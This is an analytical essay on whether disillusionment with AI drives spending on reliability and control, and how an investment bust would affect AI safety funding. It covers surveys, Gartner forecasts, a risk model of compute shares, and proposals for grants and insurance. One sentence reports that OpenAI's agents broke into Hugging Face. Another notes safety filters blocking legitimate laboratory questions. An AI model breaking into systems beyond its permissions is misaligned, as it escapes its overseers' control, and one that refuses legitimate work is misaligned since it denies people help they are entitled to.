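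Generative AI's position on the curve in 2026 is less clear. In January Gartner (2026) said that AI would be in the trough all year, but forecast that spending on it would grow by 44 percent. In July Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) described large language models as the most mature technology on its chart, and expected assistants such as ChatGPT to reach the plateau soon. Technologies don't reliably follow the curve, so these placements are more useful as a rough record of corporate buyers' mood than as predictions. Buyers became less enthusiastic, but total spending didn't fall.

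The timing of Gartner's placements doesn't fit well with the idea that disappointment creates demand for dependability. In 2025 Gartner put tools for managing AI's "trust, risk and security" at the peak, alongside the agents they are supposed to control. A year later it said the need for oversight of agents was becoming evident early, "not only after large‑scale deployment". Companies may have learned caution from generative AI and applied it to agents, but they may also have bought control tools, like the agents themselves, because everyone was talking about them.

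### Control ahead of capability

On 1 October 2026 Gartner (2026) published an AI chart that it said "puts control ahead of capability". Gartner thinks businesses now worry less about what the models can do and more about whether applications built on them are reliable and worth the money. Only 17 percent of organisations have deployed AI agents, but more than 60 percent expect to within two years. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027.

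The first two figures come from a survey of technology executives. The third is a forecast that Gartner (2025) first made 15 months earlier. The only survey Gartner published with the forecast was a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents, which does not show how many projects will fail. Gartner repeated the forecast unchanged in October, although models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

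Gartner gave three reasons for the expected cancellations: rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls. Only the last would clearly call for reliability or safety work. Gartner also sells the full charts and advice on governing AI, so its warnings that companies lack control also serve as advertising. It may still be right, but the October chart is weak evidence that buyers are already paying for control.

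### What the 95 percent figure measured

The most famous evidence of disappointment came from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wrote that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects.

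The figure concerns AI tools that companies build or buy for a particular task. Sixty percent of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had successfully put one into use. Rob Wiblin of the non-profit 80,000 Hours points out that 80 percent had never run a pilot, and that a quarter of those that did had succeeded. Journalists nevertheless reported that 95 percent of pilots had failed.

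Challapally and colleagues also defined success in two ways. Next to their chart, success meant that users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it meant deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and they measured returns after six months. A project that broke even, or needed a year to pay off, could meet the second definition but not the first. They acknowledged that six months might be too short.

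The sample is too small to support a precise figure. Five percent of 52 organisations is about three, and if three succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 percent. Only about ten organisations had run pilots, and three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of 7 to 65 percent.

Wharton business school professor Kevin Werbach objected that the report doesn't explain how it arrived at 95 percent, according to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025). Wiblin adds that the report's four contributors were working on AI agents, which the report recommends as the solution, and did not present this as a conflict of interest.

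Other surveys gave almost the opposite answer, so disappointment with generative AI, though real, is far from universal. Wharton (2025) interviewed about 800 American decision-makers that summer and reported that 75 percent of businesses were already seeing positive returns, a headline that Romero (2025) compares with MIT's in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*. Jitterbit, which sells automation software, found in 2026 that only 2.5 percent of organisations reported failure or a negative return. Executives may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that a project they approved has failed, and software vendors have an interest in good news. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive.

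### Why companies pull back

Surveys that ask why projects stop are more useful here than success rates. Four such surveys come from S&P Global (reported by CIO Dive), Harvard Business Review (reported by Fortune, 2025), the accounting firm KPMG (reported in Enterprise DNA's *Why Half of Executives Pulled Back on AI Agents*), and the communications software company Sinch (Customer Experience Dive gives the breakdown of causes).

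| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Main reasons or obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in North America and Europe | 42% of companies had abandoned most AI projects, up from 17% in 2024 | Cost, data privacy and security |
| Harvard Business Review, 2025 | Business leaders | Barriers to using agents more widely | Security and privacy (31%), quality of output (23%) |
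| KPMG, 2026 | 2,145 leaders in 20 countries | 49% had scaled back agents | Running costs outweighed benefits |
| Sinch, 2026 | 2,527 decision-makers in 10 countries | 74% had withdrawn a customer-facing agent | Exposed customer data (nearly a third), false answers or brand risk (22%), inability to find the fault (16%) |

Forty-nine percent of companies can't have scaled back agents if only 17 percent have deployed any, so KPMG and Gartner must have surveyed different kinds of companies or defined "agent" differently. S&P Global and KPMG both gave cost as the main or only explanation, while the failures in Sinch's survey mostly concern reliability and security. Sinch's customers need dependable messaging, so the company may have been inclined to ask about those failures.

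A company may withdraw an agent without giving up on it. TechRadar reports that 62 percent of the companies in Sinch's survey had agents in use. If the 74 percent that had withdrawn an agent come from the same group, at least 36 percent of companies had done so and still had one running. Some of them presumably fixed the fault.

Sinch also found that 81 percent of companies with mature rules for governing AI had withdrawn an agent, and took this as a sign that careful companies catch failures sooner. Another explanation is that those companies run more agents. If each agent has a 25 percent chance of being withdrawn, a company with five agents has a 76 percent chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with six has an 82 percent chance. One extra agent per company could therefore produce the gap.

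Companies can also protect themselves without paying for better AI. Fortune describes executives keeping agents away from customers and critical work. Gartner expected businesses to get AI mostly from their existing software suppliers while it was in the trough. The buyers Challapally and colleagues interviewed cared most about having a vendor they trusted. Choosing a familiar supplier is cheaper than testing an unfamiliar one, but it rewards reputation, which may not reflect reliability.

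### How much money goes to controlling AI

The most direct spending figures cover security. In August Gartner (2026) forecast that companies would spend $2.8 billion in 2026 on "securing AI", which includes protecting AI applications from attack, controlling how employees use AI, and enforcing company rules. The table compares this with two larger totals. In July Gartner (2026) estimated customer spending on AI models and the platforms for building with them, and in May Gartner (2026) estimated all spending on AI. The 2025 figure for securing AI is calculated from Gartner's growth rate.

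| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | $1.5 billion | $2.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Models and platforms | $39 billion | $64 billion | – |
| All AI spending | $1,765 billion | $2,596 billion | $3,493 billion |
| Securing AI, as a share of models and platforms | 3.9% | 4.4% | – |
| Securing AI, as a share of all AI spending | 0.09% | 0.11% | 0.14% |

Models and platforms are the fairer comparison, because more than half of all AI spending goes on infrastructure such as servers and chips. Either way, security's share is rising, as it should be if disappointed customers were paying for dependability. But the amounts are still small. In 2026 customers will spend about $25 billion more on models and platforms than in 2025, and $1.3 billion more on securing AI. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts, and nearly half the money for securing AI falls under "other". (Gartner's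 May forecast also includes $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity", which it doesn't define. That is 18 times as much, so it probably includes AI that defends ordinary computers.)

New laws may also have contributed to the growth. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) puts spending on AI governance at $492 million for 2026 and attributes it mainly to new laws. Gartner's August forecast puts spending on governance platforms at only $275 million, so the two figures probably cover different things.

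Fear of attack also creates demand for protection. The founders interviewed in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) treated AI safety mostly as a cybersecurity problem. One founder, Jean-Denis Greze, said that continuous security monitoring used to be too expensive, and that AI had made it worthwhile. His company is buying more protection because the tools got better and cheaper, which has little to do with disillusionment. Another founder's experience suggests that some of this demand could be temporary, since many of the flaws AI finds are in old software that needs fixing only once.

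Monitoring has no comparable spending total. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that investment in "observability", software that tracks how a language model behaves in use, would cover 50 percent of generative AI deployments by 2028, up from 15 percent. That is a share of deployments, not a dollar amount. Agent Pulse, a newsletter, reports Sinch's finding that 75 percent of companies said they were investing in trust, security and compliance, and 63 percent in AI development. These percentages count companies, so one that spent $10,000 on compliance and $10 million on development would count once in each group.

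### Dependability and thrift

Much of the new discipline is about controlling spending. Gartner said in July that corporate buyers were looking harder at costs and measurable results. In October it recommended sending easy tasks to cheaper models and setting a spending limit for each session, with an automatic cut-off. According to Dotan and colleagues, Uber used up its AI budget within months, then cut its cost per thousand model requests by almost 34 percent from the peak while using agents more.

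Some tools serve both cost control and reliability. A cut-off that stops an agent from repeating the same step indefinitely saves money and may prevent damage. Observability software records both costs and false answers, so a company could buy it only to reduce its bills. Gartner says such software has traditionally focused on speed and cost, though the priority is shifting towards accuracy.

Saving money can also make a system less reliable. Suppose a company can answer customers' questions with an expensive model, which costs $1 an answer and gets 2 percent wrong, or a cheap one, which costs $0.20 and gets 6 percent wrong. If each wrong answer costs the company $L$, the expensive model is worth buying when

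$$(0.06 - 0.02)\,L > 1.00 - 0.20$$

that is, when $L$ is more than $20. If $L$ is $10, the company should switch to the cheap model, which saves it 40 cents an answer and triples the errors.

Now suppose $L$ is $50, and hype has convinced the company that the cheap model gets only 3 percent wrong. The company buys the cheap model because the expensive one would cost an extra 80 cents to avoid 50 cents of expected losses. Once it discovers the true error rate, it upgrades, because the extra 80 cents would avoid $2 of losses. Disappointment could therefore lead customers to pay for reliability, but only if their errors are expensive. At $10 an error, the company would keep the cheap model even after learning the true error rate. At $50 an error, if a clerk could answer every question correctly for $1.50, the company would do better to drop the agent, because even the expensive model costs $2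 an answer once its errors are included.

### Whose losses count

In this example, $L$ includes only what a wrong answer costs the buyer, so the company would choose the same model no matter how much its errors cost other people.

The buyers Challapally and colleagues interviewed wanted vendors they trusted, tools that fitted their existing work, clear limits on where their data went, and systems that improved with use. None of these criteria concerned harm to people outside the business. Data limits come closest because they also protect clients, but a company that leaks its clients' data also loses their business.

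Buyers also neglect benefits that are hard to show. Asked to divide an imaginary $100 among business functions, executives gave at least half to sales and marketing. Challapally and colleagues thought this was because sales results are easy to measure, while a benefit such as fewer compliance violations is hard to present to a board. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that AI companies will also neglect work that is hard to measure, so pressure from customers may reinforce that neglect.

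Customers' interests can conflict with outsiders' safety too. A company that uses a language model to summarise invoices gains nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. A laboratory may be worse off if the filter behind that refusal also blocks its legitimate questions. Developers that want to keep such filters have to fund them with money customers pay for other things.

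Laws and insurance can make buyers pay for some of the harm their AI does to outsiders. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun selling cover for companies sued over malfunctioning AI tools. A company paying premiums for that cover has a reason to ask how often its AI goes wrong, but only where victims can identify the company responsible and sue it.

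## What would a bust do to safety funding, and could it be steadied?

Customers pay for little of the safety work that protects people outside their own business. AI developers, donors and governments pay for most of it, and a bust would affect some of them within days and others only after years.

### The AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in periods called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that no part of AI had delivered the impact researchers promised, and Britain withdrew most of its support. American government funding also fell in the 1970s. The second winter began in the late 1980s, when companies stopped buying specialised AI computers and DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its AI programmes.

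Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's explanation of the second AI winter. The government cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to harm the field, because projects that had already been approved continued until they finished. Researchers also "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, so the field got little credit for them. Meanwhile, the computers needed for AI became cheap, which upset the balance of power among researchers.

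Work that had found a use tended to survive, often under another name. Wilson counts spam filters, early search engines and software that reads printed text among the language research that people no longer think of as AI. Small groups also kept working on neural networks, which needed little equipment at the time.

AI safety hardly existed as a field during either winter, so neither is evidence of what a bust does to safety work. The mathematician I. J. Good had warned in 1965 about machines that design better machines, but nobody had a safety budget to cut. The winters still suggest that work without customers is vulnerable, and that governments may lose faith in a technology at the same time as everyone else.

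### Is the present boom a bubble?

Wang and Chen concluded in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (May 2026) that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They define a bubble as a price that expected future earnings can't justify, so they considered each kind of business separately.

| Part of the market | What supports the prices | What could go wrong | Evidence of a bubble |
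|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales and high margins | A few big customers may be ordering extra during a shortage | Weaker |
| Cloud computing | Established customers and strong finances | Companies may overspend to keep up with rivals | Weaker |
| Data centres | Scarce power and computing capacity | Chips may become obsolete before the loans are repaid | Stronger for speculative projects |
| Developers of leading models | Fast-growing revenue | Running costs are high, rivals may undercut them, and private deals are opaque | Stronger for highly valued private firms |
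| Applications | Products built into customers' daily work | Customers can easily switch | Stronger where profits are thin |

They based this view on published revenue figures, surveys and earlier research. They also proposed statistical tests, such as checking whether prices are growing explosively, but didn't run them, so the sorting is an informed judgement.

One of their checks asks whether an investment in AI infrastructure can pay for itself. The revenue it brings in each year has to satisfy

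$$\text{revenue} \geq \frac{\text{cost of building}}{\text{useful life}} + \text{running costs} + rK$$

where $K$ is the money invested and $r$ is the return investors require. Take a data centre that costs $100 billion to build and $10 billion a year to run, with investors who want 10 percent. If its equipment lasts five years, it has to earn $40 billion a year. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, it has to earn about $53 billion. A modest error about how long chips last could therefore turn a sound investment into a bad one.

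Wang and Chen saw stronger signs of a bubble in a part of the market that includes the developers employing safety researchers. (Anthropic has since listed its shares, which makes its finances less opaque.) Many donors who fund safety work outside those companies also hold AI shares, so a crash could cut company budgets and donations at the same time.

### Who pays for safety work outside the companies

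Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has paid for much of non-profits' safety work. Its grants include $36 million for Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave of this philanthropic funding depended on two stock market listings.

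Anthropic's IPO went ahead on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

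These sums move with the share price. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, then stood about 45 percent above it on 4 December. That swing added more than $50 billion to the value of the founders' promise. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a crash this winter would leave them with less to donate.

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety, since charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some. If the founders gave 2 percent of their pledged shares to safety over ten years, the gifts would be worth about $224 million a year at the offer price. After an 80 percent fall in the share price, they would be worth about $45 million a year, still more than Redwood's whole grant.

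In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, the grantmaker Austin Chen (2026) asked colleagues how likely a crash was within two years, defining a crash as an 80 percent fall. One replied that Claude's estimate was 10 percent, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen also suspected that donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early Anthropic investor, had a lot of their wealth in AI. Coefficient Giving also has AI investments, and the Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it would receive some of the proceeds.

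The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is probably the most exposed to a bust. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about a quarter of the company, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

Government money is the least exposed to a bust. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million of tax money for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Political money is more volatile. Safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on American election races in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Some of the donors work at AI companies, and one runs a cryptocurrency fund.

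Political funding can dry up quickly even without a crash, as it did for Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation. The group started with more than $100 million in 2025 but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Curi attributes the cancellation of one planned $25 million donation partly to a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

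The speeds in the table are inferences from how each source gets its money.

| Source | What the money depends on | How fast a crash would probably reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' and employees' shares | Anthropic's share price | The same day, for shares they haven't sold |
| Coefficient Giving | Its donors' wealth and its AI investments | New grants within months; existing grants would probably continue |
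| OpenAI Foundation | The value of OpenAI | New grants within months |
| Grants paid in computing credits | Whether the company that issued them survives | At once if it closes |
| Government institutes | Tax revenue and political interest | One or more budget cycles |
| Election groups | Individual donors' wealth and concern | By the next election |

In August Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, offered up to $50,000 in credits per project for safety research on models that anyone can download (Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)). Credits are unusual because a bust could end such grants but might also lead a company with idle chips to offer more of them.

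### Would a bust buy time or waste it?

A bust could help safety by slowing the race between AI companies. With fewer rivals to beat, companies might give testers months again instead of days. Governments would have time to write rules. Researchers could study existing systems before more capable ones replaced them, and engineers who had been improving models might look for work in safety. Donations would shrink, but there might also be less safety work to fund.

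Kelsey Piper described this hope in a Vox newsletter in August 2024, when critics were calling generative AI a bust. Many people she knew who worried about AI safety wanted progress to slow down, because they thought the safety problems were hard but solvable with enough time. She argued that if a company tries to build a dangerously powerful system and fails, people should be glad of the extra time.

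She instead expected to hear "it turns out we didn't need AI safety" if superintelligence didn't arrive within a few years, because many people thought of "AI safety" as a claim that it would. Someone who believed AI safety was unnecessary would see no reason to use the extra time. A version of this argument already appears in Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, which treats the financial bubble as the real danger.

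Safety workers might also be hard to replace. McAleese estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, so losing a few hundred would close whole lines of research. Some would leave the field permanently, and students would choose other subjects. Cohn and Wardlaw found that workplace injuries rise when firms are short of cash, which suggests that the remaining companies might cut precautions too.

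A bust also wouldn't remove the AI that companies have already installed. Harvard's Ash Center argues that the makers of a new technology try to build it into existing systems early, often too early, because it is then hard to remove even if it works badly. A struggling supplier might stop maintaining such a system while customers still depend on it.

The bust Piper considered didn't come, so her forecast remains untested. Which forecast is right probably depends on why investment falls. If models stop improving, the danger grows more slowly and a smaller safety budget matters less. But investors could lose money for other reasons, such as building too many data centres, while models keep improving. Wang and Chen compare data centres to the fibre-optic cables that telecom companies overbuilt around 2000, which were eventually useful even though many of their investors lost money. In the worst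 case, a crash could ruin safety's donors and likewise leave behind cheap chips that speed up research.

### How much time would make up for lost safety work?

Gan's model of how an AI developer divides its computing power gives a way to compare the two effects. In the model, a developer going at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. At that pace, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75 percent.

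At any moment, the danger per month is

$$\lambda = \left[h + k\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the AI's capability, $h$ is the danger from each month spent at that level, and $k$ is the danger from each step to a higher level. Slower progress adds months, which increases the total monthly danger but leaves the danger from the steps unchanged. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both. If $H$ is the danger added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

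Knowledge grows with time and with safety's share of computing power, $s$. Its speed, compared with the usual 5 percent share, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/0.05}$$

so half of what researchers learn needs no dedicated computing power. They might learn it by watching models that customers already use, for example.

Gan didn't model a bust, but these equations can give a rough picture of one. In the table, a bust slows every stage of progress by the same factor, and developers either keep safety's share or cut it. The percentages are the chances of catastrophe.

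| Time to reach each level | Safety keeps its 5% share | Share cut to a quarter of that | No computing power for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at full speed | 75% | 86% | 94% |
| 1.5 times as long | 59% | 77% | 91% |
| Twice as long | 43% | 66% | 88% |
| Three times as long | 22% | 43% | 76% |

If safety keeps its share, a bust that doubles the time to reach each level of capability cuts the risk from 75 to 43 percent. If developers stop giving safety any computing power, progress has to take about three times as long to keep the risk at 75 percent. A bust that made progress take one and a half times as long would therefore lower the risk if safety kept its share, but raise it if safety lost all its computing power.

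Time is valuable in this table partly because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 percent. If the research is less productive than that, delay helps less. The calculation also assumes that staff keep what they know, but some of that knowledge could disappear if a bust scattered them.

### Minimum shares for safety

One proposal would require developers to give safety research a minimum share of their computing power. Gan cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which has proposed minimum shares for both customers and safety research that outsiders can see. Gan also cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

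Taking the extra computing power from customers gives them less service for now but doesn't delay any capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress and gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate, so the same amount of computing power reduces the danger by 25 percent more. However, customers wait longer for better models.

They also wait longer for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. If customers can use those chips, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent at that point, so they lose a lot of service with each month of delay. If they can't, finishing a month earlier is worth much less. Gan therefore found that the better source depends on the value of finishing. The table compares the sources when a developer has already raised safety's share to about 15 percent by cutting its customers' share. Danger is $H$ from the equation, and lost service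 is in the model's own units.

| Who gives up the computing power | Danger removed | Service lost | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.3 | 39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 4.1 | 66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 4.1 | 37 | 0.111 |

The answer changes when customers could use about 63.5 percent of all computing power after research finishes. Above that, they are the cheaper source.

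Timing also matters. Gan let customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Spreading that loss evenly raises safety's share of computing power from 5 to 14.8 percent and cuts the risk from 75 to 58 percent. The best plan instead gives safety more than a third of computing power at the start, then lowers its share to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. That cuts the risk to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Early knowledge protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less early on because there are fewer chips and the models are worse.

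If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent. Early safety work removes roughly half of the danger in both cases, measured by $H = -\ln(1 - \text{risk})$. $H$ falls from about 1.39 to 0.71 when the risk drops from 75 to 51 percent, and from about 0.29 to 0.15 when it drops from 25 to 14 percent.

These percentages depend on the numbers Gan chose to put into the equations. Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed the 50, 5 and 45 percent split and how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. The finding that the value of finishing matters is more general, but which source is cheaper depends on those assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of computing power, it becomes the cheaper source however much customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock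 market filing that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and the company's own use, so the research share could be above or below 64 percent.

The main results also assume that the danger ends once the AI outperforms the best experts. In a version where the danger continues, a rule that costs customers the same and keeps the share for safety constant leaves the risk above 99 percent.

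Front-loading also helps if the boom ends, because nobody can cut safety work that is already done. A minimum share for safety would still let spending fall with the budget. If a company's budget falls from $1 billion to $400 million, a 5 percent minimum lets it cut safety spending from $50 million to $20 million. A rule that kept the amount at $50 million would require the company to spend 12.5 percent of its budget on safety when it could least afford to. Developers could instead pay into a trust for safety work during good years, as American nuclear plant operators pay into trusts for dismantling their reactors.

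### Public disclosure

Any minimum share for safety needs accounts that outsiders can check. Anthropic's filing says the company plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and Gan notes that the 6 percent figure for safety relied on approximate labels. The White House accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

Stock market rules could help, because a listed company has to publish regular accounts whether or not the news is good. Gan could estimate how much of Anthropic's computing power serves paying customers only because the company had to file financial statements before its listing. If companies also reported safety spending in their accounts, they could still cut it in a bust, but donors and governments would learn about the cut in time to respond.

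### Grants that rise when private money falls

Governments could raise safety grants when private funding drops. In the AI winters they cut grants instead, so a promise to step in later would be weak. A programme would be more dependable if the government set money aside in advance and released it by formula. The formula might cover half of any drop in private safety funding below its average for the previous three years. If that average were $300 million and funding fell to $120 million, the programme would pay out $90 million.

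The formula would need an agreed definition of safety work. Donors might also give less if they expected the government to make up the difference. The grants would have to arrive before researchers found other jobs, which is difficult if every project needs a new application. Extending existing teams' grants would be faster.

Donors can do something similar themselves, as many universities do with their endowments. For example, a foundation might spend 5 percent a year of its average value over the last three years. If its shares fell from $10 billion to $2 billion, it would spend about $367 million in the first year after the crash, $233 million in the second and $100 million in the third. Without the averaging, spending would fall to $100 million at once. Averaging gives grantees about two years to adjust, but it uses up the remaining money faster. Selling some AI shares during the boom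 would protect grantees better.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout argues that the few companies building the most capable AI should have to insure against catastrophes. Ordinary policies usually exclude such risks, so he doesn't expect the market to cover them on its own. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company, charge it more for careless practices, and refuse to cover it if it doesn't improve. Insurers have also paid for safety research in other industries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund his research.

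Insurance could steady safety spending because premiums would depend on a developer's risk rather than on investors' mood. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the law requires $5 billion of cover, a fair premium is $50 million a year. A testing programme that halves the risk cuts the premium by $25 million, so it is worth up to that much a year to the company in a boom or a bust. It is worth far more to everyone else because it prevents an average of $500 million of damage a year.

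Insurers can also fail in a boom. Critics of relying on them cite cases in which they underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the companies it covers, and would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. Even a single specialised insurer would have few past disasters to base its prices on, and it couldn't hold enough money to pay for the worst disasters.
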